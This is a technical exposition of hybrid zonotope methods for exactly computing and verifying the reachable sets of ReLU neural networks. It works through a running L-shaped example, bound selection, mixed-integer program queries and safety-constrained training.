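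In their theorem, Ortiz and colleagues give the size as exactly $4N$ continuous factors, $N$ binary factors and $3N$ equations. This leaves out the factors of the input domain, which their examples include. One example is a network that approximates $\cos(x_1) + \sin(x_2)$ for inputs between $-5$ and 5, with three hidden layers of 20, 10 and 10 neurons. Its graph has $2 + 4 \cdot 40 = 162$ continuous factors, 40 binary factors and 120 equations. Of the $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) combinations of binary factors, 829 give nonempty leaves. Each of these leaves is a flat facet of the network's graph, which is a surface over the input plane. *zonoLAB* (2023), a MATLAB toolbox for hybrid zonotopes, includes the same example and returns a network's graph and output set.

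In this construction, the incoming set is one operand of each generalized intersection, so its factors and equations appear only once in the result. Each neuron still requires a union, but the union joins two fixed segments with one generator each, so its overhead is the same in every layer. With a two-dimensional input box and ten unstable neurons, the graph method gives 42 continuous factors, 10 binary factors and 30 equations, while Reach-HZ, which grows exponentially, gives more than 205 million continuous factors.

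Stable neurons need no binary factor because their graph is a single segment, with $h = z$ if the pre-activation is never negative and $h = 0$ if it is never positive. Zhang and Xu (2026) use these segments and count four continuous factors, one binary factor and three equations for each unstable neuron, and none for stable neurons. But their algorithm as written adds one continuous factor and one linking equation for each stable neuron. To reach their count, a program has to skip the graph for stable neurons and treat them as Reach-HZ does.

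### The L in nine continuous factors

The running example has one input and two neurons, so the formulas predict $1 + 8 = 9$ continuous factors, two binary factors and six equations. Let $x = \xi_0$ be the input. The pre-activations $x$ and $-x$ both range over $[-1, 1]$, so $\alpha = \beta = 1$ fits exactly. The first neuron has the factors $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_4$ and $\sigma_1$, and the second has $\xi_5, \dots, \xi_8$ and $\sigma_2$. Four equations describe the two ReLUs:

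$$\xi_1 + \xi_3 = 1 - \sigma_1, \quad \xi_2 + \xi_4 = 1 + \sigma_1, \quad \xi_5 + \xi_7 = 1 - \sigma_2, \quad \xi_6 + \xi_8 = 1 + \sigma_2.$$

Two more link the pre-activations to the input:

$$\tfrac12(1 - \xi_1 - \xi_2 - \sigma_1) = \xi_0, \qquad \tfrac12(1 - \xi_5 - \xi_6 - \sigma_2) = -\xi_0.$$

The outputs are $h_1 = \tfrac12(1 - \xi_2)$ and $h_2 = \tfrac12(1 - \xi_6)$. The other seven continuous factors have zero generators, so they affect the outputs only through the equations.

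In the leaf with $\sigma_1 = -1$ and $\sigma_2 = 1$, the first neuron is active and the second is inactive. The first ReLU's equations force $\xi_1 = 1$, so the first link becomes $x = \tfrac12(1 - \xi_2) = h_1$, which lies between 0 and 1. The second ReLU's equations force $\xi_6 = 1$, so $h_2 = 0$. The second link becomes $x = \tfrac12(1 + \xi_5)$, and some $\xi_5$ in $[-1, 1]$ satisfies it for every $x$ from 0 to 1, so the leaf is the whole horizontal arm.

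If both neurons are active, the links become $x = \tfrac12(1 - \xi_2)$ and $-x = \tfrac12(1 - \xi_6)$. Neither right-hand side can be negative, so $x = 0$ and the leaf is a single point. The remaining two cases work the same way.

| $\sigma_1$ | $\sigma_2$ | Activation pattern | Possible inputs | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | $1$ | first active, second inactive | $0 \le x \le 1$ | horizontal arm |
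| $1$ | $-1$ | first inactive, second active | $-1 \le x \le 0$ | vertical arm |
| $-1$ | $-1$ | both active | $x = 0$ | the point $(0, 0)$ |
| $1$ | $1$ | both inactive | $x = 0$ | the point $(0, 0)$ |

The leaves correspond one-to-one to the activation patterns of the network, and the union of the four leaves is the L. Ortiz and colleagues also match leaves to patterns, but they use a stricter convention that counts a neuron as active only if its pre-activation is greater than zero. Under that convention, both neurons are inactive at $x = 0$, so the L has three patterns, but its hybrid zonotope has four nonempty leaves. Their one-to-one match can therefore fail when several neurons switch at the same point.

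The general construction needs nine continuous factors, far fewer than the 82 of Reach-HZ. The handmade description of the L needs only four because, unlike the general construction, it takes into account that the second neuron is inactive whenever the first is active.

### Choosing the bounds

The ReLU graph covers only the interval $[-\alpha, \beta]$, which the user has to choose before knowing the set of pre-activations. If the interval is too short, the generalized intersection discards, without warning, every input that leads to a pre-activation outside it. With $\alpha = \beta = \tfrac12$ in the running example, only inputs between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$ remain, and each arm of the L is half as long as it should be. Suppose outputs with $h_1 \ge 0.8$ are unsafe. The network produces such an output at $x = 1$, but the shortened L contains none, so the analysis would wrongly classify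 the network as safe. This error is more dangerous than over-approximation, which can only cause false alarms.

A single bad bound can remove part of the reachable set. If only the second neuron has $\alpha = \tfrac12$, its pre-activation $-x$ cannot fall below $-\tfrac12$, which excludes all inputs above $\tfrac12$. The horizontal arm then loses its outer half, even though the second neuron outputs zero there.

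Ortiz and colleagues use the same number $a$ to bound the inputs and the pre-activations, and argue that one can always make $a$ large enough. That fails if the weights amplify the input. With a weight of 2, inputs up to $a$ produce pre-activations up to $2a$, however large $a$ is. One can avoid this by fixing the input domain first and then choosing bounds that hold for every pre-activation over it. Such bounds always exist because the domain is bounded and the network is continuous.

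Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to find safe bounds. It replaces each number in the network's formula with an interval and computes the widest possible result, layer by layer. The bounds are guaranteed but tend to widen with depth because the method ignores relations between neurons. If a third neuron received $h_1 + h_2$ from the running example, interval arithmetic would give it the range $[0, 2]$, although the sum never exceeds 1. Zhang and Xu (2026) instead use CROWN, which propagates linear bounds. In this example, the linear bounds behind the filled triangle give the correct maximum of 1. Exact bounds would require solving two MILPs per neuron, which Zhang and Xu consider intractable for wide layers.

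The set is exact even if the bounds are loose, because the ReLU graph is correct over any interval and the intersection removes whatever lies outside the actual set of pre-activations. Several implementations therefore use one large bound for all neurons. Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha = \beta = 400$ for a controller whose two state variables range from $-40$ to 40, and Chung and Kousik use 40, 50 and 1,000 in different experiments.

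But loose bounds make the set harder to query, because solvers rely on its convex relaxation, the larger convex set obtained by letting the binary factors take any value from $-1$ to 1. For a single ReLU, both constructions have the same relaxation, the triangle with corners $(-\alpha, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(\beta, \beta)$. Zhang and Xu (2026) measure the looseness of the relaxation by the triangle's area, $\tfrac12\alpha\beta$, which is $\tfrac12$ for $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and 80,000 for $\alpha = \beta = 400$.

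In the running example with $\alpha = \beta = a$, the relaxation allows $h_1$ up to $\tfrac12(a + x)$ and $h_2$ up to $\tfrac12(a - x)$, so the maximum of $h_1 + h_2$ is $a$. With $a = 1$, the relaxation is the filled triangle, and one linear program rules out the unsafe outputs with $h_1 + h_2 \ge 1.5$. With $a = 400$, the relaxation contains the point $(200, 200)$, and a solver has to try values of the binary factors to rule them out. The exact set is the L in both cases. The constants in big-M encodings, a standard way of writing ReLU as a MILP, affect the relaxation in the same way.

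Wide bounds also cause the encoding to treat stable neurons as unstable. A neuron whose pre-activation ranges from 1 to 3 is always active, but with $\alpha = \beta = 400$ it still receives a binary factor. Half of the combinations of binary factors then lead to empty leaves, which the solver has to rule out. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* describes both constructions with a separate interval $[l, u]$ for each neuron, which avoids most of this waste but requires computing the intervals.

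### Reusing the graph for other input sets

Once the graph $F$ of a network over some domain is available, the reachable set of any input set $X_1$ inside that domain follows from one intersection and one projection:

$$f(X_1) = [\,0 \;\; I\,]\,\big(F \cap_{[I \;\, 0]} X_1\big).$$

As with Reach-HZ, the input set can be any hybrid zonotope, convex or not. The result has the factors and equations of both sets, plus one equation per input coordinate. If $X_1$ extends beyond the domain, the intersection drops the part outside it without warning, as it does when the bounds are too short.

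One can also restrict the outputs. Glunt and colleagues build the graph of a network that maps two inputs between $-4$ and 4 to an output between 0 and 1. They interpret the inputs as a location and the output as the cost of being there. Intersecting the graph with the half-space where the output is at least 0.5 and projecting onto the inputs gives the locations to avoid. Backward reachability uses the same idea to find the states that lead to a given target.

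Reusing the stored graph can produce a larger description than a small input set needs. In the running example, intersecting the graph with the input set $[\tfrac12, 1]$ adds one factor $\eta$ and the equation $\xi_0 = \tfrac34 + \tfrac14\eta$. Only the leaf of the horizontal arm remains nonempty, but the description still has 10 continuous factors, two binary factors and seven equations. On this input set, the first neuron is always active and the second always inactive, so an analysis started from $[\tfrac12, 1]$ would give the segment from $(\tfrac12, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$ with one generator and no binary factors. Bounds that hold over a large domain are looser than a small input set requires, so reuse is better suited to many questions about sets close in size to that domain than to a few questions about tiny ones.

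Ortiz and colleagues recommend reuse for robustness tests, which they illustrate with a network that tells handwritten ones from sevens. The network has 784 inputs, one per pixel, and ten hidden neurons, and it classifies 99.5% of the test images correctly. They surround the average image of each digit with a box whose half-width in every pixel is the same fraction of that pixel's standard deviation, then compute the exact range of the output as the fraction grows. When the fraction reaches about 0.3, the network misclassifies some images in the box, although a person can still read sample images from it.

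The size they report for this test, 824 continuous factors and 30 equations, is for a set built directly from the box. Intersecting a stored graph with another box would give 1,608 factors and 814 equations, because the old domain's 784 factors stay and each pixel adds an equation. When the bounds remain valid, a program can avoid this growth by replacing the input set inside the stored graph. The input set appears only in its own equations, the first layer's linking equations and the rows that describe $x$, so the rest stays unchanged. Chung and Kousik similarly shrink or enlarge an input set by changing the range of its factors from $[-1, 1]$ to $[-r, r]$ and keeping all the matrices.

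### Other piecewise-linear functions

The construction only requires the graph of the activation function to be a finite union of segments, so it also works for functions other than ReLU. Leaky ReLU, for example, multiplies negative inputs by a small slope $s$ instead of replacing them with zero. To encode it with the matrices of Zhang and colleagues, we only need to change the second row, setting the first entry of $G^c$ and the entry of $G^b$ to $-\tfrac{s\alpha}{2}$. The equations and the size stay the same. With $s = -1$, the same matrices describe the absolute value.

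For a function with $k$ linear pieces, one can unite $k$ segments with the one-step formula of Glunt and colleagues, which takes $2k$ continuous factors, $k$ binary factors and $k + 1$ equations. Often it is simpler to rewrite the function with ReLUs. Zhang and colleagues do this for saturation, which limits a control input $u$ to a range $[u_{\min}, u_{\max}]$ that the machine can carry out:

$$\mathrm{sat}(u) = u_{\min} + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(u_{\max} - u_{\min} - \mathrm{ReLU}(u_{\max} - u)\big).$$

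If $u$ exceeds $u_{\max}$, the inner ReLU is zero and the result is $u_{\max}$. If $u$ lies in the range, the two ReLUs give $u - u_{\min}$, and the result is $u$. If $u$ is below $u_{\min}$, the argument of the outer ReLU is negative and the result is $u_{\min}$. A controller with saturated output is therefore an ordinary ReLU network with two more layers. These layers add eight continuous factors, two binary factors and six equations per control input.

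Max pooling, which image networks use to keep the largest of several neighboring values, can also be expressed with ReLU. An older conversion rewrites $\max(a, b)$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-b)$. The last two terms add up to $b$, so the verification tool PyRAT uses $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b) + b$ instead. Finding the largest of $k$ values takes $k - 1$ comparisons, and in a hybrid zonotope each comparison then needs one binary factor instead of three.

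The PyRAT paper also lists the cast function, which converts decimal numbers to integers, among those that hybrid zonotopes represent exactly. This holds except where the function jumps from one integer to the next. A hybrid zonotope always includes the endpoints of its pieces, so at each jump it contains both the value before and the value after, although the function takes only one of them.

Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent have curved graphs, which a finite union of polytopes cannot represent exactly. Zhang and Xu (2026) point out that their method extends to these functions if a hybrid zonotope approximates the graph. If that hybrid zonotope encloses the whole curve, a proof of safety remains valid, but the computed reachable set is an over-approximation.

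## Answering questions about the set with mixed-integer programs

Building a network's hybrid zonotope takes only matrix multiplications and the stacking of blocks. This takes time polynomial in the size of the network, regardless of how many activation patterns are possible. Querying the result is harder. Bird and colleagues timed both stages on a building model with twelve rooms and four thermostat-controlled heaters. Evaluating the formulas for 100 time steps took 3.87 seconds, while finding the nonempty leaves took about 50 minutes. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* describes hybrid zonotopes as transferring the complexity of the network to a MILP solver.

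### The basic queries

All queries about a hybrid zonotope $\langle G^c, G^b, c, A^c, A^b, b\rangle$ share the same conditions on the factors:

$$A^c\xi^c + A^b\xi^b = b, \qquad \|\xi^c\|_\infty \le 1, \qquad \xi^b \in \{-1,1\}^{n_b}.$$

The set is nonempty exactly when some values satisfy them. An optimization version, which Zhang and Xu use, replaces the limit of 1 with a variable $t$ and minimizes it:

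$$\min\; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad A^c\xi^c + A^b\xi^b = b, \quad -t \le \xi^c_i \le t \text{ for all } i, \quad \xi^b \in \{-1,1\}^{n_b}.$$

The optimal $t$ is the smallest possible value of the largest continuous factor, and the set is nonempty if and only if it is at most 1. With no binary factors, the problem is the linear program for constrained zonotopes.

For ReLU networks, the optimal $t$ cannot be less than 1, because both published descriptions of a ReLU contain an equation that forces two continuous factors to the ends of their range in each leaf. The optimal $t$ is exactly 1 for a nonempty set and greater than 1 for an empty one, so a program that compares it with 1 has to allow for the solver's numerical tolerance. The optimal value also doesn't measure how far a reachable set extends into an unsafe region.

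A point $z$ belongs to the set exactly when the shared conditions and the equation $G^c\xi^c + G^b\xi^b + c = z$ have a common solution. This test is unnecessary for a network's graph, since evaluating $f(x)$ is enough to check a pair $(x, y)$, but for the reachable set the solver has to search for an input that produces $y$.

The largest extent of the set in a direction $l$ is

$$\rho(l) = \max\; l^\top(G^c\xi^c + G^b\xi^b + c),$$

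again subject to the shared conditions. Two such MILPs per coordinate give the smallest enclosing box. For a classifier, $l$ can subtract one class's score from another's, so that the sign of $\rho(l)$ shows whether the second class ever loses its lead.

To test whether the set meets a half-space $l^\top z \ge f$, one can either compute $\rho(l)$ and compare it with $f$, or intersect the set with the half-space and check whether the result is empty. Bird and colleagues recommend the second method because it only requires deciding whether a feasible point exists, which solvers can often do much faster than finding an optimum.

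Some specifications require the whole reachable set to lie inside a target set. If the target is a polytope, one MILP per side is enough to check that $\rho(l)$ does not exceed that side's limit. If the target is non-convex, we can test whether the reachable set intersects the target's complement. Because the complement formula includes the boundary, a reachable set that only touches the target's edge from inside fails this test.

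### Checking for unsafe outputs

Let the reachable set have factors $\xi$ and matrices with subscript $f$, and let the unsafe set $U$ be a hybrid zonotope with factors $\eta$ and matrices with subscript $u$. An output is unsafe if both sets contain it, so Zhang and Xu combine the intersection formula with the emptiness test. The MILP minimizes the largest absolute value $t$ among the entries of $\xi^c$ and $\eta^c$, subject to

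$$A^c_f\xi^c + A^b_f\xi^b = b_f, \qquad A^c_u\eta^c + A^b_u\eta^b = b_u,$$

$$G^c_f\xi^c + G^b_f\xi^b + c_f = G^c_u\eta^c + G^b_u\eta^b + c_u,$$

with all binary factors equal to $-1$ or $1$. The network is safe if and only if the optimal $t$ is greater than 1.

The L-shaped reachable set of the running example needs only one binary factor, $\beta$, in its handmade description. Its points are $(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\xi_1,\; \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\xi_2)$, with $\xi_1 + \xi_3 = \beta - 1$ and $\xi_2 + \xi_4 = -\beta - 1$. Let the unsafe set be the box around $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ in which both outputs lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Its points are $(\tfrac12 + 0.2\eta_1,\; \tfrac12 + 0.2\eta_2)$, so the equations that join the two sets reduce to

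$$\xi_1 = 0.4\,\eta_1, \qquad \xi_2 = 0.4\,\eta_2.$$

MILP solvers usually start with the convex relaxation, in which $\beta$ can take any value from $-1$ to $1$. Since $\xi_1$ cannot fall below $-0.4t$ and $\xi_3$ cannot fall below $-t$, the first equation of the L requires $1.4t \ge 1 - \beta$. The second requires $1.4t \ge 1 + \beta$. The smallest $t$ that satisfies both is $\tfrac57$, at $\beta = 0$. This is below 1 because the relaxation is the filled triangle, which overlaps the box.

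The solver then branches by fixing $\beta$ at each of its two allowed values and solving a linear program for each, which brings the total to three. With $\beta = 1$ the second condition becomes $1.4t \ge 2$, so the smallest possible $t$ is $\tfrac{10}{7} \approx 1.43$. With $\beta = -1$ the first condition gives the same value. This is greater than 1, so the box contains no output of the network.

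With more binary factors, the solver repeats this branching. It abandons a branch as soon as the relaxation there rules out a solution, but in the worst case it has to try all $2^{n_b}$ combinations. The unsafe set's factors also add to the MILP's size, though Zhang and Xu's estimate includes only those of the reachable set. A complicated unsafe set can contribute most of the binary factors. In one experiment in *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*, the unsafe set contributes 22 of the MILP's 26 binary factors. The network's three hidden neurons contribute three, and the input set contributes one.

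### Finding a violating input

When the MILP finds an unsafe output, its solution also contains the input that causes it. The factors of the input set remain in the network's hybrid zonotope, so the rows that describe the input turn the solution into a concrete $x$:

$$x = G^c_x\xi^c + G^b_x\xi^b + c_x.$$

Suppose the unsafe box in the example is 0.4 lower, with the first output between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second between $-0.1$ and 0.3. The joining equations are now $\xi_1 = 0.4\eta_1$ and $\xi_2 = 0.4\eta_2 - 0.8$. For $\beta = 1$, the L requires $\xi_2 = -1$, so $\eta_2 = -0.5$, which is allowed. One solution has $\xi_1 = \eta_1 = 0$, which gives the input $x = \tfrac12\xi_1 - \tfrac12\xi_2 = \tfrac12$. The network does map this input to the unsafe output $(\tfrac12, 0)$.

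In a set built from ReLU graphs, the binary factors of the solution also give the activation pattern of the violating input. Because the set is exact, the violation is real. Running the network on the computed $x$ is still sensible, since the solver satisfies the equations only up to its tolerance.

### Listing the nonempty leaves

Safety checks need only one solution. To plot the set or convert it to separate polytopes, however, one needs every combination of binary factors that gives a nonempty leaf. A simple method is to solve the MILP repeatedly and exclude each combination once it has appeared. If the solver has found $\beta^*$, the inequality

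$$\sum_i \beta^*_i\,\xi^b_i \le n_b - 2$$

rules out $\beta^*$ and nothing else, because the sum equals $n_b$ at $\beta^*$ and drops by 2 for every entry that differs. The process stops when the MILP has no solution left.

Bird and colleagues instead search the binary tree that contains these leaves. If the set at a node is empty, every leaf below it is empty too, so the search can skip everything below that node. In the version of the running example built from ReLU graphs, the first level of the tree fixes $\sigma_1$ and the second fixes $\sigma_2$. On the full input set, all four leaves are nonempty. If the input set is $[\tfrac12, 1]$, the first neuron is always active, so the node with $\sigma_1 = 1$ is empty and the search skips the two leaves under it.

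A search can also extend the tree from an earlier search. Set operations keep the old equations and add new ones, so a combination of binary values that was already impossible stays impossible. If an earlier search listed the nonempty leaves and later operations added $k$ binary factors, Bird and colleagues' algorithm fixes the old factors at each leaf's values and searches only the $k$ new ones. This replaces one large search with many small ones, although the worst case remains exponential.

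If the tree follows the order of the network's layers, each node needs only a linear program. When the bounds on the pre-activations are valid, any input that matches the pattern chosen so far also has some pattern in the remaining neurons, so the program can leave those neurons out. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* approximates a sum of a cosine and a sine with a 40-neuron network whose tree has 829 nonempty leaves. Each of the tree's 40 levels has at most 829 nonempty nodes, each with two branches to test, so the search needs at most 66,320 linear programs instead of $2^{40}$. This search resembles how the star algorithm splits sets.

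The running time depends mainly on the number of nonempty leaves. In Bird and colleagues' four building models, that number rose from 39 to 410,605, while the average time per leaf stayed between 2.2 and 7.3 milliseconds. To plot the sets, they converted each leaf to a polytope given by inequalities. When a leaf was too complex, they drew an outer approximation from its extent in 250 directions, so a plot of an exact set may be slightly too large. They advise using hybrid zonotopes where such conversions are unnecessary.

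### The same program in big-M form

Verification with MILPs is older than hybrid zonotopes. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used a big-M encoding, in which large constants switch inequalities on and off. For a neuron with pre-activation $z$ between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, output $h$ and a variable $a$ that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive, the encoding is

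$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,a, \qquad h \le z - l\,(1 - a).$$

The second and fourth inequalities give $h = z$ when $a = 1$, and the first and third give $h = 0$ when $a = 0$.

The hybrid zonotope of a ReLU contains the same four inequalities. In the notation of its graph over $[-\alpha, \beta]$, let $l = -\alpha$, $u = \beta$ and $a = \tfrac12(1 - \sigma)$. Then the output is $h = \tfrac{\beta}{2}(1 - \xi_2)$, and $h - z = \tfrac{\alpha}{2}(\xi_1 + \sigma)$. The equations have allowed values for the slack factors $\xi_3$ and $\xi_4$ only if $\xi_1 \ge -\sigma$ and $\xi_2 \ge \sigma$.

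| Condition on the factors | Equivalent big-M inequality |
|---|---|
| $\xi_2 \le 1$ | $h \ge 0$ |
| $\xi_1 \ge -\sigma$ | $h \ge z$ |
| $\xi_2 \ge \sigma$ | $h \le u\,a$ |
| $\xi_1 \le 1$ | $h \le z - l\,(1-a)$ |

This equivalence also holds for fractional values of $\sigma$, so with equal bounds the two encodings have the same relaxation. The hybrid zonotope therefore gives the solver essentially the same problem in different variables when there is a single question about a single network. Bird and colleagues likewise found similar average query times when they compared hybrid zonotopes of their building models with a MILP written directly from the system's equations.

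The hybrid zonotope adds a set that other operations can use. A program can map it, intersect it with another set, attach it to a second network or feed it back into a control loop, and each result is again a hybrid zonotope with known matrices. One can write a MILP for any of these problems by hand, but the formulas for these operations produce it automatically. Ortiz and colleagues emphasize this flexibility, especially for control loops, when they contrast their method with earlier MILP verification.

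Representing a network's reachable set as a hybrid zonotope does not remove the NP-hardness of the reachability problem. A computer can build the hybrid zonotope in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time test for whether any hybrid zonotope is empty would let it solve the reachability problem in polynomial time. Because that problem is NP-complete, such a test exists only if P = NP. Even one layer is enough to make the problem hard. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) considers objectives that combine a linear function of $z$ with a linear function of $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, where $z$ ranges over an ordinary zonotope. A closed formula gives the optimum when there is no ReLU term, but adding that term makes the problem equivalent to verifying a two-layer network, which is NP-hard.

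### Exact output ranges for an image classifier

Ortiz and colleagues' robustness test on handwritten ones and sevens shows that a large input doesn't necessarily make the MILP hard. The 784 pixels add only continuous factors, and the two hidden layers of five neurons each add ten binary factors in total, which have at most 1,024 combinations.

The network's single output should be $+1$ for a one and $-1$ for a seven. For each box around a digit's average image, one MILP finds the smallest output and another finds the largest. When the box is small, the range of outputs is narrow and close to the correct value. The range widens as the box grows, and at about 0.3 standard deviations it includes outputs that belong to the other digit.

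A sample of test images cannot provide such a range. On the 2,163 test images, the outputs for each digit spanned almost the whole interval from $-1$ to 1, although very few classifications were wrong. The MILP covers every image in the box, including ones that nobody would write, because the box lets each pixel vary independently. Ortiz and colleagues show readable images from the box at 0.3 standard deviations. These are random samples, not the misclassified images, but no image in that box differs from the average by more than 0.3 standard deviations in any pixel.

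### Training with constrained zonotopes

When a verifier finds an input that causes a violation, engineers can add it to the training data and retrain the network, but correcting the network's behavior on that input may cause a violation on another. Chung and colleagues instead used the overlap between the exact reachable set and the unsafe set as a training signal.

The method represents the reachable set as a list of constrained zonotopes and intersects each one with the unsafe set. For piece $i$, the emptiness LP computes $v_i^*$, the smallest value that the largest factor can take. The piece is safe if $v_i^* > 1$, so the loss $1 - v_i^*$ is negative for safe pieces. Reducing this loss through training requires the gradient of $v_i^*$ with respect to the network's weights and biases. Differentiating the optimality conditions, a system of equations that holds at the LP's optimum, gives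 the derivative of $v_i^*$ with respect to each entry of the matrices $A$ and $b$. The chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to the weights and biases.

The ten-neuron test network learned the function $(x_1^2 + \sin x_2,\; x_2^2 + \sin x_1)$ on the square $[-1,1]^2$, with the constraint that its outputs avoid the square $[1,2]^2$. After 1,000 iterations with this constraint, the loss for overlap with the forbidden square was zero to four decimal places. The mean squared error was 0.0127, compared with 0.0039 for ordinary training. The constrained run took about five hours, mostly because of the long list of constrained zonotopes, while the ordinary run took half a second.

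### Training with scaled hybrid zonotopes

Chung and Kousik replaced the list with one hybrid zonotope, which also allows non-convex input and unsafe sets. They could not simply reuse the old loss, since the largest factor says so little about a ReLU network's set. Instead, they let only selected factors of the input set range over $[-r, r]$, keep the usual limits for all others, and solve

$$r^* = \min\; r \quad \text{such that some input in the scaled set leads to an unsafe output}.$$

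This is a MILP with one more continuous variable than the ordinary feasibility test. If $r^* \le 1$, the network is unsafe, and $r^*$ is the smallest scale at which the input set still produces an unsafe output. If $r^* > 1$, the network is safe, and the input set could grow by that factor before producing an unsafe output.

In the running example, suppose outputs with $h_1 \ge 0.8$ are unsafe. The smallest unsafe input is $x = 0.8$, so $r^* = 0.8$ and the loss $1 - r^*$ is 0.2. If training can change the weight $w$ on the first output, an input is unsafe when $wx \ge 0.8$, and $r^* = 0.8/w$. Reducing $w$ reduces the loss, which becomes negative once $w$ is below 0.8.

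Chung and Kousik differentiate a convex relaxation of the MILP, because the solution of the MILP itself can stay the same under small changes to its matrices or jump suddenly, so its gradient can be zero or undefined. They add a logarithmic penalty to the relaxation that keeps the variables away from their limits. The solution then changes gradually with the weights, and the optimality conditions of the penalized problem provide the gradient. After every five iterations, they solve the exact feasibility MILP with Gurobi, and they stop training once the unsafe intersection is empty. Any other complete verifier could perform this check.

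Without the penalty, the relaxed scale is never larger than $r^*$, and loose bounds can make it useless. In the example with $w = 1$ and pre-activation bounds $\pm a$, the relaxation allows $h_1$ to be as large as $\tfrac12(a + x)$. The relaxed scale is 0.6 for $a = 1$. It is zero for every $a \ge 1.6$, and a small change in $w$ then leaves it at zero. Chung and Kousik used $a = 50$ in their main experiments, so the penalty probably supplied much of their gradient.

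### Runtimes up to 240 neurons

The main experiments used the same function, input square and unsafe square as the 2021 work. The table gives the time for one weight update, the time for one exact check, and the total time until the check confirmed safety.

| Hidden layers | One update (s) | One MILP check (s) | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.081 |
| 30 | 0.025 | 0.008 | 0.107 |
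| 60 | 0.140 | 0.026 | 2.767 |
| 120 | 1.205 | 0.101 | 11.046 |
| 240 | 11.885 | 0.317 | 47.855 |
| 120, 120 | 11.755 | 0.423 | 47.444 |
| 80, 80, 80 | 11.832 | 1.396 | 48.722 |

On the same computer, the constrained-zonotope method took 3.7 seconds with 10 neurons and about 27 minutes with 20, and it timed out with 30.

The MILP was not the bottleneck, even though 240 binary factors have about $1.8 \times 10^{72}$ combinations. This surprised Chung and Kousik, who suggest that Gurobi's internal optimizations may explain it. The two-dimensional input is another likely reason. In a single layer, 240 neurons switch along 240 lines, which divide the plane into at most 28,921 regions, so almost all combinations are impossible. With the same number of neurons, the check took more than four times as long for three layers as for one.

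Computing the gradient took 97.9% of the training time for the network with 240 neurons. It requires inverting matrices whose size grows linearly with the number of neurons, so the time grows roughly with the cube of that number. Since the check is much faster than an update, Chung and Kousik suggest checking large networks more often. They ran each experiment only once and left out the ordinary training loss, so the results do not show how much accuracy the networks lost when they became safe.

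Two further experiments used non-convex sets. In one, a controller with three hidden neurons had to keep a double integrator inside a region made of two convex parts. Training took 625 iterations and 12.6 seconds. The result depended strongly on the settings. Scaling five of the input set's nine continuous factors worked, but scaling all nine failed because the input set is then empty for every $r$ below 1. Chung and Kousik also shrank the unsafe set slightly to avoid false alarms at the boundary, so a check against it proves only that the system stays in a slightly enlarged region.

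In the other experiment, a network with 20 hidden neurons learned to choose maneuvers for a drifting car that had to park without hitting obstacles. A second network, with 24 hidden neurons, predicted the car's path. Training took 80 iterations and 13.7 seconds. The safety guarantee also depends on the second network's prediction error, which Chung and Kousik estimated from samples, so the guarantee is not a proof about the car itself.

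The method applies only to fully connected ReLU networks. It also cannot detect when no choice of weights makes the network safe, in which case training continues without success.

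## Tighter relaxations and smaller representations

A MILP solver can check a network with 240 binary factors in a third of a second only because it discards most combinations of binary values without trying them. It skips a branch when the branch's convex relaxation is empty, or when the relaxation's best value is no better than a solution it already has. A looser relaxation gives weaker bounds, so the solver has to branch further before it can discard combinations.

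Every hybrid zonotope $Z$ satisfies

$$Z \subseteq \mathrm{conv}(Z) \subseteq \mathrm{relax}(Z),$$

where the convex hull $\mathrm{conv}(Z)$ is the smallest convex set that contains $Z$. Glunt and colleagues call $Z$ sharp if its relaxation equals its hull, and trace this definition to work by Jeroslow and Lowe from 1984. A linear function has the same maximum over a set as over its hull. For a sharp hybrid zonotope, a single LP therefore gives the exact extent in any direction, without branching.

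Sharpness depends on the description as well as the set. The L-shaped reachable set of the running example, built from ReLU graphs, is sharp with pre-activation bounds of $\pm 1$ but not with $\pm 400$. A sharp description can still require branching. The handmade description of the L is sharp, but the solver needed three LPs to show that the L doesn't intersect the box around $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, because that box intersects the L's convex hull.

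### The relaxation of one ReLU

Both published encodings of a single ReLU relax to the same triangle. In the encoding of Zhang and colleagues over $[-\alpha, \beta]$, let $\sigma$ take any value from $-1$ to $1$. The slack factors then have allowed values exactly when $\xi_1 \ge -\sigma$ and $\xi_2 \ge \sigma$. With $p = \tfrac12(1 - \xi_2)$ and $q = \tfrac12(\xi_1 + \sigma)$, the points of the relaxation are

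$$(z, h) = p\,(\beta, \beta) + q\,(-\alpha, 0), \qquad 0 \le p \le \tfrac{1-\sigma}{2}, \quad 0 \le q \le \tfrac{1+\sigma}{2}.$$

A suitable $\sigma$ exists exactly when $p$ and $q$ are nonnegative and $p + q \le 1$. The points are therefore the weighted averages of $(\beta, \beta)$, $(-\alpha, 0)$ and $(0, 0)$, which fill the triangle with these corners.

Ortiz and colleagues intersect a parallelogram with a copy that $\sigma$ moves between two positions. The parallelogram consists of the points with $0 \le h \le a$ and $0 \le h - z \le a$. When $\sigma$ varies continuously, the copy slides from one position to the other, and its intersection with the parallelogram is

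$$0 \le h \le \tfrac{1+\sigma}{2}\,a, \qquad 0 \le h - z \le \tfrac{1-\sigma}{2}\,a.$$

With $p = h/a$ and $q = (h - z)/a$, these are the earlier conditions with the sign of $\sigma$ reversed. The result is the same triangle with $\alpha = \beta = a$.

This triangle is also the convex hull of the ReLU's graph, so the description of one ReLU is sharp over its interval.

### Two identical neurons

A network built from sharp ReLU graphs need not be sharp. For example, with one input $x \in [-1, 1]$ and two identical neurons, $h_1 = h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the reachable set is the segment from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, which is convex and so equals its own convex hull.

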